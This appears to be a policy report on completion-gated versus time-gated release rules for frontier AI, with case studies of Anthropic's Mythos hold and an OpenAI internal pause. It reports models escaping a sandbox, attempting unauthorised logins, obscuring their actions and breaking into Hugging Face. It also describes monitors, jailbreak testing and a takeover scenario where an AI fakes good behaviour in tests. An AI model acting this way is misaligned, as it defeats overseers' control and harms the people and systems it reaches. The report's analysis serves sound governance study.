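# Completion-gated and time-gated rules for releasing frontier AI models

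## The two kinds of release rule and what each guarantees

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind the assistants Claude and ChatGPT. A company that has built one must decide when its own staff may use it and when the public may. Rules about these decisions come from company policies, statutes and government requests. Most of these rules hold a model back for a while, but they differ in what ends the hold.

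A completion gate bars a step, such as public release, until the developer has finished a defined assurance activity. This is work intended to justify confidence that the model is safe, such as a set of tests, an outside audit or a written argument. California's SB 53 sets a completion gate for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on its evaluations and its assessment of catastrophic risk, according to the summary in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

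A time gate bars a step until a fixed minimum period has passed, whatever anyone finds during it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has committed to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for its own AI research, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. A law can include both kinds of rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines one that would require testing and auditing and also set speed limits to keep AI systems from improving their successors at full speed. A combined rule goes further and makes one release depend on both a minimum wait and a finished activity or satisfactory result.

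Time gates and review deadlines are easy to confuse because both are given as a number of days. A review deadline limits how long a reviewer, often a government agency, has to act. If the reviewer has not acted by the deadline, the release either goes ahead by default or stays barred, depending on the rule. Under a 30-day time gate, the developer cannot release before day 30. Under a 30-day review deadline with release by default, the reviewer cannot hold the model past day 30, and the developer may release on day 6 if the reviewer has finished by then.

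One proposed framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate each frontier model. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticises this arrangement, concluding that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If a proper review takes 40 days and the deadline is 30, the developer could release the model with the review three-quarters done.

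### What developers do between training and release

Training and testing overlap. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Along the way it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) at one point in training, and staff test these as they appear. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three companies and found that they typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The policies also set conditions for halting if the company's safeguards prove insufficient.

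The tests cover several kinds of danger. Developers report them in a document released with the model, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested how far the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how much it could speed up AI research, how well it could break into computer systems, and whether it behaved as Anthropic intended. Anthropic also tested the safeguards that block dangerous requests. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran its own tests of how much the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

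In its April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it turns test results into a decision. Specialists evaluate several checkpoints, looking at both the release candidates and the trend during training. They use automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm. They write up their findings, collect internal comments and pass the file to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes the final determination under Anthropic's voluntary risk policy.

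Much of this is judgment. Claude Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objectively scored tests that they no longer measured its limits, so Anthropic's staff relied on noisy trends and the impressions of colleagues who had used it. Under a completion gate, whether the work is finished is therefore partly a matter of opinion.

A safety case is one way to open that opinion to inspection. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and six industries in the UK already use the method. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI. In this version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe, in a particular setting and over a particular period, is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. An evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, then assesses the argument.

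To make the argument, the developer first describes the whole system and how it plans to use it. It then turns the vague claim that nothing terrible will happen into a list of specific outcomes to rule out, such as the weights leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that customers will follow the terms of service. Finally, it breaks the system into parts, argues that no part alone is likely to cause any of the listed outcomes, and considers what the parts could do together.

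Clymer and colleagues sort the supporting arguments into four types. The developer may argue that the model is incapable of the harm, that controls such as monitoring would prevent it, that the model can be trusted to behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the model. They expect developers to rely on the later types in this list as models grow more capable. Each type depends on evidence that can be weak. An argument from incapability, for example, holds only if the testers were about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who will later use the model.

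A completed safety case can also be wrong. Clymer and colleagues cite a concern from the older literature that safety cases leave out whole threats and that evaluators fail to notice the gaps. They add that the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod MR2, a British military aircraft, raised a similar concern. They propose that outside experts argue in a "risk case" that the system is dangerous, so that the evaluator hears both sides. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

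### Four choices that every rule makes

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three settings that the designer of a waiting period can adjust: whether the wait lasts for a number of days or until the developer meets a condition, what it blocks, and when it starts. Completion gates have the same settings, and any rule also needs someone to decide that the hold is over.

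A hold ends when the developer meets the exit criterion, the stated condition for going ahead. The criterion can be a date, a finished piece of work or a good result. SB 53 requires a published report, which a developer can deliver even if the results are alarming. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the US think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting in which a model that fails may not be released to the public. Some holds have vaguer criteria. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a new frontier model, and Amodei said he could extend it if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Outsiders have no way to check whether the company has met that condition.

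Rules also differ in whether they block public release, internal deployment (use inside the company, including for building the next model) or further training. Most existing rules deal with public release, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) describes the risks this leaves open. Testing before sale suits cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can do damage before it has any customers. Thieves may steal it, an employee may secretly misuse it, or the model itself may act against its makers' wishes during internal use or even training. METR notes that theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end the risks from use by no longer using the model, but the weights can be stolen for as long as it keeps them.

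The AI Futures Project goes further, suggesting that delaying public release alone may do harm. During the delay, the company keeps using the model to build a stronger one, and outsiders know less and less about what the best AI can do. The project tentatively recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too, though it concedes that delay probably reduces the near-term risk of misuse. The disagreement is therefore largely about where the worst danger lies. Delaying public release makes sense if the worst danger is an outsider using the model to make a weapon, but it comes too late if the worst danger is a badly behaved model helping to design its successor.

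A time-gated rule must specify whether the testing period starts with the first checkpoint, the final one, or one similar enough to the version the company eventually deploys. Starting earlier gives testers more time, but with a model that may differ from the one people will use. A completion-gated rule has the same problem, since it must specify whether tests on an early checkpoint count.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two firms racing to release to show how much the starting point can matter. Each firm's product gets better and safer the longer the firm works on it, and the first to release takes the larger share of the market. Fear of coming second makes both firms release at a time t*, earlier than is best for society. Qi then adds a compulsory delay of Δ days that begins when a firm announces its product is ready, and assumes that all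 development stops at the announcement, as it does when a drug company submits a drug for review.

The firms respond to a delay of Δ days by announcing Δ days earlier. If they would have released on day 100 with no rule, a 30-day delay leads them to announce on day 70 and still release on day 100, with a product that has had 30 fewer days of work. In Qi's worked example, quality after t days is 1 − e^(−γt), and harm is the square of the gap between quality and 1. If γ is 0.01 per day, an illustrative value chosen here, the delay raises harm by about 80%.

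In Qi's analysis, a minimum quality standard does much better than the delay and can bring about the best release date. But quality there depends only on development time, so the standard amounts to a minimum number of days counted from the start of development. The delay therefore does worse because its count starts too late, and a count that started earlier would work as well as the standard.

The result rests on two assumptions that real cases may not meet. The first is that harm falls as quality rises, which fits a buggy product better than a model that is dangerous because it is capable. The second is that the developer cannot change the model after announcing it. Allowing repairs during the wait would weaken the incentive to announce early, but the released version would no longer be the one that testers examined. A rule-maker has to accept either the stronger incentive to announce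 early or the mismatch between versions, unless it can find a workable definition of "similar enough".

The remaining choice is who decides whether a model has passed the gate. At Anthropic, the company's own officers decide. Third Way would leave the decision to a mandatory review, and safety cases usually go to a regulator. Time gates are easier to check, because anyone can tell whether a date has passed, whereas judging whether an evaluation is finished takes expertise and access. Someone must still decide which models a time gate covers and which checkpoint started the waiting period, so annawang proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor.

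### What follows from each rule

A completion gate guarantees that an activity took place, but not that it was thorough enough to find anything. It also doesn't guarantee a good result unless the rule requires a pass. A time gate guarantees only that the required time has passed.

Suppose, for example, that a thorough test programme for a new model takes 40 days, a shallow one takes 5, either counts as a finished assessment, and the time gate is 30 days. These figures are invented but plausible. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that a British government institute had three working days with one Anthropic model, while the European Union's code of practice for such models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

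Testing and the time gate's 30-day wait both start on day 0, when training ends. A careful developer runs the thorough programme and a hurried one runs the shallow programme, and each releases as soon as it has finished testing and the rule allows. If testing takes T days, the developer releases on day T under the completion gate, and on day 30 or day T, whichever is later, under the time gate.

| Rule | Developer | Release day | Testing done by then |
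|---|---|---|---|
| Completion gate | Careful | 40 | Thorough, 40 days |
| Completion gate | Hurried | 5 | Shallow, 5 days |
| Time gate, 30 days | Careful | 40 | Thorough, 40 days |
| Time gate, 30 days | Hurried | 30 | Shallow, 5 days, then 25 idle days |

Neither rule affects the careful developer, which would have tested for 40 days anyway. Under the completion gate, the hurried developer can release on day 5, having fully met its obligation. Under the time gate, it must wait until day 30 but will still have done only five days of tests. The time gate doesn't require any testing, so a developer that did none could also release on day 30.

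Whether the 25 idle days are wasted depends on the purpose of the rule. Amodei wants the wait before internal use partly to slow the acceleration of AI research by AI systems. Idle days serve that purpose as well as busy ones, but they add no confidence in the model.

However, the time gate would probably lead some hurried developers to test for longer, though it doesn't guarantee this. Under the completion gate, every extra day of tests delays the release by a day, so a developer in a race has a reason to stop early. Under the time gate, the first 30 days of testing still use staff and computing power, but they don't delay the release, so skipping them gives a developer no lead over its rivals.

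A 30-day hold also has to match the time the work takes. If better tools cut the thorough programme to 20 days, the careful developer would have to wait ten idle days. If newer models need 90 days of study, the hold covers only a third of that time. A completion gate adjusts in both cases, provided that someone insists on the thorough programme.

Requiring a pass helps because the developer can no longer run the tests, get a bad result and release the model anyway, but how much it helps depends on the quality of the tests. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic held an early version of Claude Mythos Preview back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block. The assessment found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and the model went into internal use.

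Over the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. The model took reckless shortcuts, pushed through technical obstacles in dangerous ways and sometimes tried to obscure what it had done. Anthropic reported that testing during the 24-hour window had caught none of the most concerning behaviours. It attributed this partly to the short window, which encouraged staff to look for blatant failures, while rare failures turn up only in a large number of records. It also said that the automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and that the few people with access could not reproduce the variety of real use.

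A longer wait would not solve that last problem. The serious failures came to light when many employees used the model on real work under monitoring. A 30-day hold on everything except testing would have prevented those incidents during the hold, but it would probably also have kept Anthropic from learning about the failures until the hold ended.

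## Anthropic's release conditions and the hold on Claude Mythos

Anthropic's 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview applied only to use inside the company. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public for months longer, without relying on the release conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that it writes, interprets and amends. Those conditions are a completion gate, and Anthropic's own officers decide whether the company has met them.

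### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of protections, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

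Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, still had a gate of this kind. Staff compared a new model with a list of capability thresholds. If the model fell well short of them, Anthropic could release it with its ordinary protections. If it had crossed one, Anthropic could release it only with the stricter ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and stronger defences against theft, and after a further assessment to confirm that ASL-3 was enough. A bad result therefore held the model back until those protections were in place, even if testing was finished.

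Anthropic had already loosened several details. The first version required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with training efficiency. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that the round before the change finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It blamed the three-month interval for pushing teams to test often rather than thoroughly. If that is right, relaxing the schedule may have strengthened the gate.

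Other changes are harder to defend in that way. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from many people using a model without filters, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger.

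### The conditions now in force

On 24 February 2026, the day Mythos went into internal use, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite. Its main argument was that the risk to society depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same structure.

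The assessment starts from four capability thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- AI with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of its own successors.
- AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

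Doubling here means making two ordinary years of progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace does not count, even if progress would slow without AI tools. The policy specifies no tests for any of the thresholds. Anthropic's specialists collect evidence and base their arguments on it, and the company concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

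Anthropic has two lists of required safeguards, one of what it plans to do and one of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The lists are similar for known weapons, where Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. They differ widely for automated research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor a malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list is a set of tasks: doing ambitious security research, logging all critical development activity, systematically testing the model's behaviour, and publishing the results. Anthropic says it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

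Anthropic bases the decision on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff draft the report and comment on it much as they do for a system card. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether it is adequate and what development or release may follow. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

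Outside review is required if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. They can receive the report up to a week after the Board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so a release decision can come before the review.

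The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic may also pause in other situations, and the policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

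| Part of the policy | Earlier versions | Version 3.4 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready | Pause, whatever rivals do | Promise to delay in two situations that depend on rivals | Looser |
| Tests | Named in advance at first, later a duty to show distance from the thresholds | Evidence and argument, no named tests | Looser |
| Published account of risk | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular report on overall risk, covering some internal models | Tighter |
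| Outside scrutiny | Expert input on assessments | Independent review in some cases, or whenever the Trust asks | Tighter |

Anthropic's rewritten policy still requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve deployment decisions, and it keeps the promise of ASL-3 protections. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The blogger thezvi therefore goes a little too far in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by objecting that the rewrite left no gate before deployment. But the analysis has no pass mark, which puts the policy closer to SB 53's published report than to Anthropic's original promise. Anthropic publishes more under the new version, but outsiders have fewer grounds for saying that it must not release something.

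### The hold on Mythos

Anthropic stated in the April system card that its decision to withhold Mythos from general release did not stem from the policy's requirements. It had assessed the model against the four thresholds and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Its concern was hacking, which has no threshold of its own in the policy. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The promises to delay did not apply either, because Anthropic judged that Mythos had not crossed the automated-research threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

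On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos for defensive security work. They included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that when the programme expanded in June, each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

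| Date in 2026 | Days since internal use began | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | 42 | Launch partners, many of them already users for several weeks, and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | 98 | Expansion announced, to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | 105 | The public, with filters (Claude Fable 5), and partners with fewer filters (Claude Mythos 5) |

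The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic as saying that before a wider release it needed "to make progress in developing cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a model from its less powerful Opus line. Anthropic gave no score that the safeguards had to reach and no date for a decision. In May it announced plans to make similar models more widely available, again without a timeline, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). By the end of that month it was telling customers to expect them soon.

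The safeguards that allowed Anthropic to end the hold are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a user of Fable 5 asks about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry, or appears to be extracting the model's abilities to train a competitor, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate attacks.

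Anthropic had fairly substantial evidence that the filters worked. In a programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filters for all kinds of requests. One external partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with one of 30 publicly known tricks, and the model complied with none. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

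That may well be a sensible standard, but Anthropic set it out in the same post that announced the model had met it. In April it had spoken of safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, and an outsider could not have predicted from that wording whether the institute's finding would extend the hold. Anthropic also chose to release quickly with overly broad filters, which turn away legitimate biologists and security researchers, instead of waiting until it could make the filters more precise.

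### What the hold gained and cost

The clearest gain from the hold was time for defenders. By 22 May, partners using Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. The figure comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, which people then have to patch. Anyone with unfiltered access could have looked for the same flaws to attack them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on one publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. The hold also gave Anthropic time to build filters that did not exist in February.

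The hold prevented Anthropic from selling its best model to most customers. It also disadvantaged everyone outside the partner programme, including smaller security teams and researchers who might have studied the model's behaviour. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later cited the hold as evidence of the company's restraint.

Another drawback was that outsiders could not tell whether the hold was still necessary. It had no end date or review date, so Anthropic never had to explain on a particular day what was still missing. A scheduled explanation, say every 30 days, would have given outsiders something to check while leaving the hold open-ended.

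The policy's publication duties filled this gap poorly. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish an analysis when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant extra risks. Anthropic published on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began and some weeks after its launch partners had received the model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that Anthropic probably breached the duty on public deployment, because the launch partners could affect much of the internet, but finds it unclear whether Anthropic breached the internal duty. The policy did not define "public deployment" or set a deadline for determining whether an internal model posed significant extra risks.

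The author calls much of this nitpicking, with little bearing on the largest risks. It matters more for the design of release rules, because a 30-day limit does little to constrain a company that decides when the 30 days begin. Version 3.4 reworded the duty, but the 30 days still run from Anthropic's own determination.

### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement for its next release, offering Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei tied the end of the pause to improvements in the company's misuse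 filters, which Anthropic had judged robust enough for Fable 5 less than six months earlier. The two judgments are compatible because whether a filter is good enough depends on what the model can do, so a developer has to meet this condition again for each new model.

The pause has the same weakness as the Mythos hold, because "improved filters" could mean a small gain or a large one, and Anthropic will decide which. By contrast, the delay to training that Amodei announced in the same essay has a provisional end in January.

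Anthropic has also used narrower exit criteria. Earlier in 2026, after Claude took unauthorised actions, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These criteria give a team a reason to finish the work and define when it is done. A release pause also gives the company a reason to hurry, since it cannot sell the new model widely until the pause ends. But without defined criteria, the company can also end the pause by accepting less complete work.

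*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, although the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The law would resemble Anthropic's own 2023 promise but apply to the whole industry, which would answer the company's objection to pausing alone.

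### The gap between internal and public models

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos while the public waited for it. The AI Futures Project bases its objection to gates on public release on this difference between internal and public access. It describes a loop in which a company uses a new AI internally to do research and help build a stronger successor, then releases the successor to the public. If the successor is able and inclined to seize power, it does so. Otherwise the company puts it to work internally, and the loop repeats.

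The catastrophe in this story happens after public release, but its cause comes earlier, when the AI doing the research shapes its successor's goals. A badly behaved AI that has taken over a company's research can pass its goals on to everything built afterwards, and so can an AI that secretly serves a few people. A check just before public release would therefore come after the successor's goals had been shaped.

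The project also doubts that such a check would work. A system capable of taking over might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competing companies and governments would be eager for its help. Even if nobody approved its release, it might escape, or thieves might steal the weights and release it.

The project thinks that delaying release also does harm. Delay leaves outsiders uninformed about the best AI, gives the few people with access power over everyone else, and denies outsiders tools that might help them coordinate or do safety research. The project thinks a partner programme such as Glasswing misses most of the benefits of wider release, and it tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

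Misuse is the strongest reason to disagree, and the project works through it by time scale:

- In the near term, delay probably reduces the risk.
- Over roughly one to five years the effect is less clear. Gradual public release teaches people what the dangers are and lets many more defenders prepare.
- In the long run, the worst threats may come from technologies that much more advanced AI invents. Then it matters more how well society has handled the arrival of that AI, and the project thinks delay is probably harmful, though not conclusively.

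The type of misuse matters too. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hampering defenders much. This is harder with hacking, where attackers and defenders want much the same help. The project allows that the best policy against misuse might be to keep defenders' models permanently well ahead of attackers'. It doubts that companies would have the discipline to keep this up, and if they gave way, the public would face a sudden jump in capability that nobody had prepared for.

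Public release also lets other developers use the model to speed up their own AI research or train on its outputs, which leaves less time to prepare and gives the leading developer less room for caution. The project considers this perhaps the largest drawback of public release. It guesses that the benefits outweigh the drawback, but says it is far from confident.

The Mythos record partly supports both positions. The reckless behaviour that Anthropic recorded in the first weeks happened inside the company, so a hold on public release could not have prevented it. But the partner programme found thousands of flaws without giving attackers the same tool, and immediate public release would have reduced that benefit. The two sides were also weighing different harms. The project considered whether the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe and thought it did not. Anthropic had reached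 a similar conclusion, but held the model back because of the risk of cyberattacks that would fall well short of a catastrophe.

Nobody has measured the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models well. The project counts time from 24 February and gives "4 months and counting". That treats Mythos itself as unreleased, although Fable 5 went on sale on day 105, before US export controls interrupted access. Counting days also shows little about how much more capable the internal model was. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So in June the public got roughly what some staff had been using in February, with certain topics blocked. The gap was therefore at least about three and a half months, and wider if Anthropic had a better internal model by June. A proper measurement would compare the best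 internal and public models on the same tests on the same day, which only Anthropic could do or allow.

For models close to automating AI research, the project would reverse the usual order and have companies release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. It recognises that internal use helps a company learn how a model behaves, as it did with Mythos, but would rather companies learned this from lower-stakes work. It also accepts that delaying public release might be worthwhile as a first step towards delaying internal use. Anthropic's later 14-day wait before internal use is a small step of that kind.

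## OpenAI's 2026 internal pause and the missing test for ending it

Anthropic has not yet ended its November pause, so it is unclear what it will accept as improved filters. OpenAI has already completed a pause. In 2026 it stopped its staff from using a new model, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored their access.

### The pause and the restart

OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. It once got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to limit what it could reach, and posted its work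 on a public site against its instructions.

Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction like this, but the new one often kept trying. In some sessions, each of its steps looked acceptable, but together they led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, so they were poorly suited to catching this.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which kept it behaving as intended for longer. It also built a monitor that reads a whole session and can stop it and alert the user, and gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

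OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Outsiders therefore learned of the pause only after it ended, and OpenAI did not say how long it had lasted.

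The hold led to finished work, which a time gate would not have guaranteed. But OpenAI did the work, designed the test and graded the result itself. It named no outside reviewer and had not published any standard the monitor had to meet before staff could return.

The replay was also fairly weak evidence. OpenAI did not say how many cases it replayed or what share of the bad actions the monitor caught. If it replayed 20 randomly chosen failures and the monitor missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 clean results in a row would occur about one time in twenty. The actual cases were not a random sample, since OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to such failures. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

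The severity judgments are also debatable. In one of the misses, the model tried without good reason to log into other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before taking effect. These actions did little harm partly because they failed. A reviewer who graded the attempts might have called them serious, and OpenAI had published no scale that would settle the question.

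### A condition that the decision defines

OpenAI already had a voluntary policy for deciding when it may develop or deploy a dangerous model, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is the counterpart of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, and it must also have them during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold.

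The framework describes some of the thresholds in detail. For example, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, such as four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The framework does not define that standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model got that far.

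At the High level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, advises on whether the safeguards meet this standard. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

This makes the exit criterion circular. If safeguards are sufficient whenever the leadership finds them sufficient, no restart that the leadership approves can break the rule. By contrast, an outsider with the right data could show that a model had crossed a capability threshold and that OpenAI had failed to act. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not address the level of assurance.

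The framework does commit OpenAI to choosing, for each safeguard, a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" that it should reach. The company may well have numbers for particular safeguards, but it sets them case by case and does not promise to publish them before it decides. It can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

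The framework barely covered the behaviour that caused the pause. It treats a model's tendency to undermine safeguards and its ability to act alone for long periods as research topics, and sets no thresholds for them. It requires protection against a misaligned model if its hacking ability is High, but only before large-scale internal use, and OpenAI's use was limited. OpenAI did not refer to the framework when it explained the pause.

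A company can define adequacy separately from its own approval, as protection against theft shows. The research organisation RAND has described five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. A company can fail to reach one of these levels even if its executives are satisfied with its security.

### OpenAI's defence of judging case by case

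OpenAI's main argument is that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Its evaluations had missed the failures that limited use exposed, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic. An exit criterion written before the model went into use would probably have listed tests the model could already pass. The restart was also limited, monitored and easy to reverse, so a mistake would have done much less harm than a mistaken public release.

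This is a good argument for restarting on a small scale, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published no criterion. Although OpenAI could not have written the right test before it knew about the failures, it could have written one between pausing and running the replay by specifying which cases it would use, what share the monitor had to catch and what counted as serious. That would have taken little extra time and stopped the company from setting the threshold after seeing the results.

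A written criterion would also have made the scope of the restart clear. On 21 July, a day after describing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that it had deliberately run without its deployment safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from later tests that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, it supports the safeguards, but it also means that testing them could not show whether the company's models were safe in settings where they were switched off.

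### The holds on Astra

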